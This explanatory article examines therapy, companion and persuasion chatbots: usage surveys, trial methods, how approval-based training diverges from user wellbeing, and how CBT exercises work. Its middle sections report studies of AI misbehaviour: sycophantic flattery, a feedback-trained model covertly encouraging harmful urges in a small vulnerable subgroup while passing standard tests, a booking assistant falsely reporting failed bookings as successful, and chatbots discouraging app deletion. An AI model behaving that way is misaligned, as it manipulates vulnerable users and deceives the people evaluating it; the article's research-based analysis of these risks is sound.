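# Chatbots Designed to Change Users' Mental States, and Where Their Use Is Appropriate

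## What are these systems, and who uses them?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, by text or voice. Most chatbots do jobs whose results lie outside the user's mind, such as booking a table, tracing a parcel or fixing code. Others are designed to change the user's mental state, which is what a person feels, believes, wants or intends at a given time, including lasting conditions such as depression. People use these chatbots because they feel low, lonely or afraid, or because a researcher would like them to reconsider a belief.

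A therapy chatbot is designed to reduce psychological symptoms with psychotherapy techniques, usually from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Wysa is a long-running example, which its maker offers as self-help for stress, anxiety and low mood. A companion chatbot offers friendship, romance or company over many conversations. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK have used an AI* describes companions as artificial personas, often with a human-like avatar, an adjustable personality and a long memory, and lists Replika, Character.ai and Nomi among the popular ones. Replika's maker, Luka, advertises it as "the AI companion who cares".

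A persuasion chatbot is designed to change a belief, an attitude or a habit. The researchers Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand built DebunkBot to talk people out of conspiracy theories by answering the evidence each person finds convincing.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini belong in this group only because of how people use them. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) describes the company's assistant as not designed for emotional support, but analyses 131,484 conversations in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling or companionship from it. Some of the longer coaching and counselling conversations turned into companionship, so the four kinds overlap in practice.

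### From ELIZA to large language models

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who often repeated clients' words back to them. This style suited ELIZA because the program could reuse a user's words without understanding them. It searched each typed sentence for a keyword, swapped "my" for "your" and "I" for "you", and put the result into a stock phrase. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA might respond with a question about how long she had been unhappy.

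Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. This alarmed him, though he was more alarmed that some psychiatrists took automated therapy seriously. Kenneth Colby and colleagues suggested, also in 1966, that one computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some kinds of work, including therapy, no matter what computers became able to do.

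Computerised therapy stayed mostly in research settings for decades. According to *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the internet and personal devices made it possible to deliver at scale only in the past twenty years or so. Woebot and Wysa reached phones in the second half of the 2010s. Woebot, founded by the psychologist Alison Darcy, had been tested in a randomised trial by 2017 and closed its app in 2025. Both began as rule-based chatbots, which follow scripts and decision trees that people have written in advance, so a clinician could read every line they might send. For example, when a user taps "anxious", the program moves to the branch for anxiety, asks what thought is causing the trouble, and offers a list of common thinking errors to check it against.

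ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, instead runs on a large language model (LLM), which composes each reply afresh. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) describes an LLM as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next. After "I have been feeling so", it might give "tired" 20%, "anxious" 12% and "Tuesday" almost 0%. The program picks a word, adds it to the string, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Then they train it to produce good responses, for instance by giving it example answers to imitate or by using a second model to grade its attempts. Nobody can read the replies beforehand, because the program generates them only after the user writes. By July 2025, some 700 million people were using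 ChatGPT each week. The popular companion chatbots also run on LLMs, as do newer therapy products such as Ash.

### How many people use them for emotional support?

Estimates of the share of AI users who turn to it for mental health range from 3% to 70%, according to a review cited in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. The estimates differ in large part because researchers surveyed different groups and counted different things.

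The most dependable figures for the US public come from polls that recruit people at random. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults that February and found that about half used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults had used one to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five had used one for emotional support.

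KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults at almost the same time and found that 16% had got any mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. This question was wider than Pew's, and 11% of adults had looked up symptoms or conditions. Only 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's 10%. Newsday reports an Elon University poll in which 27% of Americans brought chatbots "personal, emotional or social queries", a still wider category that included entertainment.

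Surveys of commercial panels give much higher figures. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, and 35% said they used AI for mental health support at least once a week. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only a fifth of under-30s had ever done so. People who sign up to answer online surveys probably use AI more than other people do, so the random samples deserve more weight.

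Growth in use is best documented among young people. The think tank RAND surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Almost as many, 19.8%, had received professional counselling.

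British figures look higher, again partly because of what the surveys asked. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* covers companionship and social interaction as well as emotional support, and reports that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for such purposes in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts, reports 31%, but this is a share of regular LLM users, not of the population. Electronic Specifier reports that 79% of Britons aged 18 to 24 have used an AI companion. That is so far above the other figures that respondents may well have understood "companion" to include ordinary assistants.

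People with a mental health condition report more use, but the best-known figure for them is often quoted without its qualification. Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*, surveyed 499 US adults with a condition and found that 48.7% had used an LLM for psychological support. According to the published version, *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources*, the survey included only people who had used an LLM in the past year, so the figure for everyone with a condition must be lower. Ajmani and colleagues repeat the 48.7% as 49% of Americans with mental health concerns, and *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* does much the same. A Dutch survey of 771 adults with a present or past condition found 38%.

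Emotional use appears to make up a small share of activity in companies' own logs. Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled ChatGPT conversations, and 1.9% of the messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic classified 2.9% of roughly 4.5 million Claude conversations as "affective." Its later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations, but that category includes careers and money, so the higher figure does not show that emotional use doubled.

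These small percentages are compatible with the surveys, because the logs count messages or conversations while surveys count people. If someone sends ChatGPT 99 messages about recipes and spreadsheets and one about a break-up, only 1% of their messages are about the break-up, but a survey counts them as a full user. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day. The ChatGPT sample also leaves out deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18, and people probably delete intimate conversations more readily than ones about recipes. Even so, the logs are evidence against the popular claim that therapy and companionship are the main use of generative AI. That claim rests on a hand-collected set of online posts and articles, which Chatterji and colleagues consider unrepresentative.

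### Why do people turn to a chatbot?

Speed is the reason people give most often. In KFF's poll, 65% of those who had used AI for physical or mental health said that getting quick information or support was a major reason for using it. The pattern looks similar among people who use AI specifically for mental health support. When the makers of Ash withdrew it from the market, many of its users moved to general-purpose assistants. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* asked 157 people who used such assistants for mental health support why they chose them, and 78% named instant access and 74% named cost. Most (77%) wanted advice or help with a problem, and 55% wanted to vent or feel heard.

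People use AI for health partly because human care is expensive or hard to get, and these barriers affect some groups more than others. In KFF's poll, about a fifth of all AI health users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, compared with a third of those with household incomes under $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health (30% against 14%).

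Some people turn to chatbots for emotional support because they prefer a listener who is not a person. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions in which users valued constant availability, anonymity, the absence of judgement and not owing anything in return. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, and some cited fear of burdening others as well as lack of access to professionals. Neither study shows how common these motives are, because people chose to post or respond. But secrecy is common, as 63% of the young users in RAND's survey had told nobody about their use.

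It is less clear whether chatbots replace human help or add to it. Among KFF's respondents who had used AI for mental health, 42% later followed up with a mental health professional, but most did not. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the journal paper on the RAND survey, reports that the odds of use were nearly twice as high among young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician, so at least some of them used a chatbot in addition to medical care.

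Users judge the results much more favorably than the wider public does. In RAND's survey, 92% of young users rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 36% of US adults think chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for depression, while 17% think they mostly help. Among adults under 30, the age group that uses chatbots most for support, 41% think they mostly hurt and 23% think they mostly help, and a smaller share were unsure.

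### How can researchers tell whether a chatbot helped?

Neither set of opinions settles the matter. RAND's researchers caution that high ratings may reflect sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. People also tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did.

Researchers therefore begin with a standard measure of symptoms. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression, such as how often in the past two weeks a person has had little interest or pleasure in doing things. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. Someone who scores 1 on six questions and 2 on the other three has a total of 12, in the moderate range of 10 to 14. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum of 21. A total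 of 9 is just under its usual threshold for moderate anxiety. Both are screening tools, and a score is not a diagnosis.

A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns people to the chatbot or to a comparison group. This makes the groups similar on average, both in how ill they are and in how likely they are to recover without help, so a difference at the end probably comes from the treatment. Suppose 200 people start with an average PHQ-9 score of 15, and after eight weeks the chatbot group averages 10 and the comparison group 12. The chatbot group improved by 5 points but would have improved by 3 anyway, so the chatbot's effect is 2 points.

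How much that effect means depends on what the comparison group got. A waitlist control gets nothing until the trial ends. People on a waitlist know they are missing out, and some may put off seeking other help, which can make any treatment look good by comparison. An active control gets another intervention, such as a self-help text or a general-purpose assistant, so the comparison tests whether the chatbot adds anything beyond attention, effort and the expectation of feeling better.

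Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert results into an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of the spread of scores). If scores in the example have a standard deviation of 5, the effect size is (12 − 10) / 5 = 0.4. If the comparison group had read a self-help book and averaged 11, the same chatbot would have an effect size of 0.2. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.4 means that about 66% of the chatbot group end up better off than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. Papers label the effect size d, g (which includes a correction for small samples) or SMD (standardised mean difference).

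## How do they differ from task assistants?

A therapy, companion or persuasion chatbot succeeds only if it changes the user's mental state, whereas a task assistant succeeds if it achieves the right result outside the user's mind. For example, a chatbot asked to book a seat on the 9:40 train to Leeds succeeds if the seat is booked, whether or not the passenger enjoyed the conversation.

Researchers used to sort chatbots, which they call dialogue systems, into task-oriented ones that make bookings and open-domain ones that chat about anything. In *Social Influence Dialogue Systems*, Chawla, Shi and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a chatbot that persuades a reluctant person to exercise fits neither group, because it has a definite goal that the user may not share. They proposed a further category, social influence dialogue systems, which change users' opinions and behaviour by influencing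 what they think and feel. Their examples include counselling by text message and haggling on Craigslist.

That category differs in two ways from a definition by aim, which covers systems whose purpose is to change the person. Chawla and colleagues class companion chatbots as open-domain systems, although a chatbot that relieves loneliness changes how someone feels. They also include haggling bots in the category, although these change a seller's mind only to get a lower price. Because the price determines whether a haggling bot has succeeded, its aim is closer to that of a task assistant working for the buyer.

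Grodniewicz and Hohol, in *Therapeutic Chatbots as Cognitive-Affective Artifacts* (2024), distinguish cognitive artifacts, which help with a mental task, from affective artifacts, which change how someone feels. A shopping list is a cognitive artifact because it replaces remembering with writing and reading, while a photograph of a dead grandmother can be an affective one. A customer-service chatbot is a cognitive artifact because it replaces reading a long returns policy with answering a few questions. A therapy chatbot is both. It might ask whether the thought "I'm a failure" is an example of black-or-white thinking, which is an easier question than what is wrong with the thought. CBT assumes that changing the thought will change the feeling.

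Almost anything can alter someone's mood, even an empty candy wrapper a colleague leaves on your desk. Grodniewicz and Hohol therefore consider only objects that alter feelings in a fairly regular, predictable and goal-oriented way.

### What follows when the target is inside the user?

A change in someone's mental state is harder to observe than a train booking, which the railway's database records. To find out whether a user's depression has lifted, the developer has to ask, preferably weeks later and with a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9. Grodniewicz and Hohol note that follow-ups in chatbot studies are rare or short, so it is largely unknown how long any benefits last. It is much easier to find out whether the user liked the conversation, and Chawla and colleagues recommend measuring that separately from whether the influence worked.

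The conversation may also change how the user judges the chatbot. If a booking assistant sends a passenger to the wrong city, he knows that the booking went wrong. But if a chatbot has spent a month agreeing with a user that her friends are against her, she will judge its advice partly by beliefs it helped to form.

It is also harder to decide what the chatbot should aim for. A passenger using a task assistant can tell it he wants to go to Leeds. For a man who dreads parties, it is less obvious whether a chatbot should help him tolerate them or stop minding that he stays at home. He may have a view, and so may his doctor, the chatbot's developer and an employer who pays for the app. His own view may also change once he is less anxious.

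Finally, a reply that pleases a user now may not help them later. Let x be what the user has written and y a possible reply. Let A(x, y) be the reply's average immediate rating, counting a thumbs-up as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. Let B(x, y) be how much better off the user is after four weeks than they would have been without the reply. Training on ratings moves the chatbot towards the reply a with the highest A, but the user needs the reply b with the highest B. The user therefore loses B(x, b) − B(x, a), which is zero when the same reply scores highest on both measures. This loss is often small for task assistants, because users usually notice errors such as being sent to the wrong train.

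### A worked example

Suppose many users with an average GAD-7 anxiety score of 11 ask whether to skip a friend's birthday party. A chatbot could reassure them that staying at home is a healthy choice, or it could suggest going for half an hour and help them plan it. The reassuring reply gets a thumbs-up from 90% of users and a thumbs-down from 10%, so its approval is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The reply with the plan gets 60% thumbs-up and 40% thumbs-down, so its approval is 0.2.

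Four weeks later, the reassured users have kept avoiding parties and average 12. Those who got the plan average 8, and similar users who got no reply still average 11. The later benefit is therefore −1 for reassurance and +3 for the plan, so reassurance leaves the user 4 points worse off than the plan would.

Let p be the share of users who get reassurance. Average approval is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, so training on ratings pushes p up. Average benefit is −p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 4p, so it falls as p rises.

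| Share of users reassured | Average approval | Average GAD-7 after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 10 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 11 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 12 |

The developer sees approval rise as the chatbot reassures a larger share of users. The chatbot helps the average user at first, but it has no net effect when it reassures 75% of users and does harm beyond that point.

A developer could instead reward A + wB, where w is the weight on each GAD-7 point. Reassurance would score 0.8 − w and the plan 0.2 + 3w, so the plan would score higher whenever w is above 0.15, a fairly small weight. But approval data arrive within seconds, while measuring B requires a questionnaire a month later and a comparison group.

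Sycophancy is one result of this gap. When users prefer agreement, a chatbot trained on their approval will tend to agree with them. Optimising for engagement, such as time spent or return visits, can have a similar effect, because a user who has got over his fear of parties has less reason to open the app, while one who needs reassurance may return before every party. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, call it "social reward hacking" when an AI system uses social cues to win short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. They stress that this can happen without anyone intending it. One of their examples is Replika chatbots discouraging users from deleting the app. An engagement reward would favour that behaviour, though the example does not show that training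 caused it.

### What happens when developers train on approval?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this kind of training with simulated users. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models. In a therapy-style setting, the simulated users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds of retraining, the chatbot was encouraging users to act on these urges.

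That is unsurprising, since the researchers had set up the users to reward it. In a second, more worrying version, only 2% of the users would reward encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told them apart by cues in their background descriptions. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this, and the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

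The countermeasures did not work well. Safety examples made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began nudging users out of making the trip. These experiments used simulated users and models that were small even in 2024, so they show that the incentive can produce targeted harm, but not how often commercial chatbots cause such harm.

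In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it on the strength of their response. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

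Later experiments found the same preference in real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed either to justify their behaviour or to condemn it. On seven-point scales, people with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than the other group did. They also rated its replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Both groups called their chatbot "objective" and "fair" about equally often, so people with the agreeable one don't seem to have noticed the flattery.

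The comparison chatbot had instructions to treat people's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the experiment compares flattery with criticism. A balanced chatbot might have produced results closer to those of the flattering chatbot. The experiment also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs or replace the user's own values and decisions. Even the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

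Ratings differed when the harm seemed to have already happened. Users who had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI wrote and then regretting it, gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave more than average. This pattern is consistent with people approving of harmful replies unless they notice the harm. The evidence is only suggestive, because users choose whether to leave a rating and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

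Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that developers train to predict which replies people prefer and then use to grade a chatbot's answers. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, choosing answers by these grades did not much change how common such replies were. So broader training can offset some of the influence of raw ratings, though in this test it did not make disempowering replies much less common.

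### Which version of the user should count?

Measuring people a month later would solve only part of the problem, because someone would still have to decide what counts as better. In the party example, better means a lower GAD-7 score, which is reasonable if the user came for help with anxiety, but the score wouldn't show whether she should leave her husband.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes the difficulty mathematically. Standard methods assume a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action. The paper lets this rule depend on the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, written as θ (theta). The AI's actions can change θ and therefore how the person scores what the AI does next.

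In the main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one he is shown at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each further one at +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning further ahead can help in other cases, such as clickbait, which pleases people at first but later erodes their trust, so no single time span is safe.

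Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule fails Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that follows his original preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so restrictive that the best action is often to do nothing. One of the restrictive rules permits only influence that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no AI, which leaves inaction as the only option in Bob's case.

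We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. Bob's numbers would also fit a man who hates his first run and then comes to love running, and few people would object to a chatbot that got him started. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence is the main point of some products, including therapy chatbots. They hope that designers can find acceptable compromises without a complete theory, as people do when they help each other.

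Kirk and colleagues extend the argument to long relationships. They define socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. The relationship can change both what users want and how they rate what they get, so developers can't treat either as fixed. Kirk and colleagues suggest looking at three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection with others. A companion that always agrees might please users in the moment but leave them less able to handle a disagreement with a friend. The paper is theoretical and doesn't explain how to weigh one need against another, but it gives developers something to measure besides ratings.

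### Where do the hard cases fall?

A tutoring chatbot is meant to change what a student knows and believes, so it belongs in the same category as therapy chatbots. But two of the difficulties are milder for tutors, because an exam can show whether the student has learned fractions, and hardly anyone disputes the right answers. What students approve of can still differ from what benefits them, since a student with homework due tomorrow may well prefer a tutor that hands over the answers.

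A coding assistant that tells a frustrated programmer "this error catches everyone out" is still a task assistant, because it has failed if she feels better but her program still crashes. Chawla and colleagues allow for such cases by separating task content from social content, such as small talk and empathy, which can build rapport and help with the task. The distinction is less clear if the developer trains the assistant on thumbs-up ratings. A rating records how the user feels about a reply, so the training rewards the assistant for producing a state of mind, and users may rate praise for bad code as highly as a correction. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant went wrong in this way.

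A general-purpose assistant can be either kind, depending on the conversation. Someone may ask ChatGPT to convert a recipe and, later that night, ask it whether her husband still loves her. Only the second conversation raises all four difficulties, so it makes more sense to classify conversations than products. The second use is not marginal. In the roughly 4,000 Claude conversations with signs of emotional attachment that Sharma and colleagues examined, users most often treated the assistant as a substitute therapist.

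Rules and safety tests usually apply to whole products, so someone has to decide whether to classify a product by its design, marketing or actual use. Design alone is a poor guide. OpenAI admits that personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" when it released the sycophantic update, and its release process included no test for sycophancy. Marketing matters because it affects how much people trust a product, but a company can change its marketing without changing the chatbot. Actual use is closest to the risk, but it would be unreasonable to hold a railway company responsible because one passenger confides in its booking assistant.

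The most workable way to classify a chatbot is by how people actually use it, once that use is common enough for the maker to know about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published counts of emotional conversations, so they know their assistants are used this way. Design and marketing still determine how much evidence the maker should provide. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression should have trials showing that it works. The maker of a general-purpose assistant has promised less, but it should at least test how the assistant handles personal conversations and not treat a thumbs-up as proof that one went well. The law often applies based on the maker's intended use, which can leave out general-purpose assistants.

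## How does a conversation with a chatbot change someone's mental state?

A therapy chatbot communicates only through words, so it can help only by getting the user to do something, such as question a gloomy thought, leave the house or face a fear. Older rule-based chatbots show most clearly how CBT exercises do this.

### A scripted session

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes an early version of Woebot whose conversations lasted between 90 seconds and ten minutes. Woebot began by asking users what was happening in their lives and how they felt, and they could answer with a word or an emoji. It gave lonely users a line of sympathy and offered to help anxious users with whatever was causing their anxiety. It then taught an idea from cognitive behavior therapy through a short video or a word game about thinking errors. It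 also asked users to set a goal, checked on it later and sent them a weekly chart of their moods.

The program followed the same decision tree for everyone in the study. Users could also type freely, and at certain points software classified their text to choose the next branch. On the first day, Woebot told users it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

A complete CBT exercise in this format has four steps. The chatbot first checks the user's mood to get a starting point. The user then fills in a thought record, which covers what happened, what they thought and how the thought made them feel. Next, the chatbot asks what evidence there is for the thought, and finally the user plans what to do based on the answer. A scripted chatbot can ask all these questions, but it can't judge the answers. If a user gives "because I'm useless" as evidence that they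 are useless, the chatbot moves on to the next question.

*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) describes a middle type, the hybrid chatbot. Wysa, for example, used machine learning to work out a user's mood and intention, then picked from a large stock of prepared replies.

### What do developers add to a language model?

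An LLM only continues text, so developers add several parts to turn it into a therapy chatbot. The first is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the program places before every conversation. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system prompt written for GPT-4o to deliver behavioural activation, which treats depression by getting people to plan worthwhile activities without waiting until they feel like doing them.

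The prompt gave the chatbot an encouraging, curious personality, limited each message to 30 words, and required it to refer users to emergency services if they disclosed suicidal thoughts. It also divided the session into seven phases, each with a goal, a test for when to move on, and examples of good and bad dialogue. The developers put the formatting rules at both the start and the end of the prompt because LLMs can drift from their instructions in a long conversation. In early tests, a freer version strayed from the treatment, so the developers made the chatbot follow the phases in a fixed order.

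Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of expert replies. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, took several attempts. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), the first version expressed suicidal thoughts, and the second tended to blame users' problems on their parents. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, the developers used expert therapist–patient dialogues based on CBT for the version that reached a clinical trial.

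The program also adds memory, because an LLM retains nothing between replies. Within a conversation, the program resends the earlier messages each time. To remember things from one week to the next, it saves notes and adds them to later prompts. A note that a user plans to phone her sister on Saturday lets the chatbot ask about the call on Sunday. Mistaken notes persist too. If the program saves "sister is unsupportive" because the user was angry that day, every later session starts from that description.

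A risk classifier is a separate model that checks messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal intent. When its score passes a threshold, an escalation rule determines what happens next. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 messages come from users in danger, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It catches 18 of the 20 but also raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct. A lower threshold would catch more of the 20 but raise more false alarms.

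This is one reason to involve people. In Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Therabot's developers explain that an alert makes a button flash on the screen, linking the user to emergency and crisis lines. A member of staff also calls or texts the user, which an app with no staff on call can't offer. Meanwhile, the chatbot keeps talking, because the developers think that cutting off someone in distress could make things worse. During the trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

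### One exchange, three chatbots

The central technique of CBT is cognitive restructuring, in which the client identifies a distressing thought, tests it and replaces it with a more accurate one. In an invented example, Nadia opens a therapy chatbot because a friend hasn't answered her message for two days. The chatbot asks how sad she feels from 0 to 100 (a mood check), and she answers 70. It then asks what went through her mind when she last looked at her phone (identifying the automatic thought). Nadia writes "She's had enough of me" and says she is 80% sure of it.

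The chatbot tells Nadia that two days is a long wait when a friendship matters (reflection of feelings). It then asks what she actually knows about the silence (Socratic questioning, which helps clients reach their own conclusions). Nadia knows only that her friend hasn't replied. When the chatbot asks whether this has happened before (testing the evidence), she remembers that her friend went quiet for a week in March while moving house, then invited her to dinner.

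The chatbot suggests that Nadia may be guessing what someone else thinks (naming the thinking error, here mind-reading). It asks how she would put the thought more fairly (forming a balanced thought). She writes, "She's slow to reply when she's busy, and I don't know what's going on this time." Her belief in the original thought falls to 40% and her sadness to 45. Finally, she plans to suggest coffee on Saturday and see what happens (a behavioural experiment).

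The technique aims for an accurate thought, which is often but not always more comforting than the original one. The chatbot hasn't told Nadia that her friend adores her, and she hasn't concluded it herself, because that may not be true.

Different chatbots would handle the key moment differently:

| Type of chatbot | Possible reply to "She's had enough of me" | Strength or weakness |
|---|---|---|
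| Scripted | "That sounds hard. Which thinking error could this be? Choose mind-reading, all-or-nothing thinking or catastrophising." | Teaches a useful idea, but would send the same reply if the friend really had ended the friendship |
| Purpose-built LLM | "Two days is a long wait when a friendship matters to you. Has she ever gone quiet before?" | Helps Nadia find evidence, provided the model keeps to the method |
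| Agreeable general-purpose assistant | "I'm so sorry. You deserve friends who make time for you. Maybe take a step back from her and do something kind for yourself." | Comforts her, but treats the thought as a fact and suggests acting on it |

The agreeable reply is invented, but real chatbots tend to respond similarly. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* compared how therapists and three chatbots (ChatGPT, Replika and Pi) responded to the same client messages. Over two scenarios, the chatbots asked for more detail 3.4 times on average, compared with 6.6 for therapists. They also made more suggestions (7.4 versus 3), offered reassurance more often (1.6 times versus 0.2), and wrote more than three times as many words.

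Therapists who read the chats praised the chatbots' empathy but thought they gave advice before knowing enough. For example, Pi told a client whose girlfriend had reacted angrily that he deserved someone who respected and supported him. One therapist called this risky and possibly unfair to the girlfriend. The client's messages followed a fixed script, so the study couldn't show whether asking more questions would have improved the conversation.

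Before ChatGPT, researchers tried to teach models which kind of reply to give at each moment. The best-known attempt is ESConv, a collection of supportive conversations that Liu and colleagues introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021). It draws on the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills and has three stages, which *FiSMiness* (2025), a later project that used the data, lists as exploration, comforting and action. Each supporter's message carries one of eight labels, which *Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?* (2023) defines: question, restatement, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, suggestions, information, and others. A model could predict a label, then write a reply to match it.

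In these terms, the agreeable assistant skips exploration and goes straight to reassurance and suggestions. But the scheme covers the kind of support friends give, not professional therapy, and it doesn't list challenging a thought as a strategy. Self-disclosure is also awkward for a chatbot because it has no life experiences of its own to share. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the dataset covers too few counselling strategies and real situations for a full counselling system.

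### Which parts of the conversation help?

Nadia felt better after examining her thought, but she might have felt better after any friendly conversation. Researchers can use mediation analysis to find out whether a particular step matters. To estimate the effect of increased activity, for example, they multiply the hours of activity a chatbot adds each week by the change in symptoms associated with each extra hour. If a chatbot adds 3 hours and each hour is associated with a 0.5-point fall on the PHQ-9, activity accounts for a 1.5-point fall. If the chatbot's total effect is a 2-point fall, activity accounts for three-quarters of it.

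This calculation can mislead if something else affects both activity and mood. For example, someone whose depression lifts because she has found a job will probably go out more as well. Measuring activity first and mood later helps, but a better test would randomly assign people to versions of the chatbot with and without the planning exercise.

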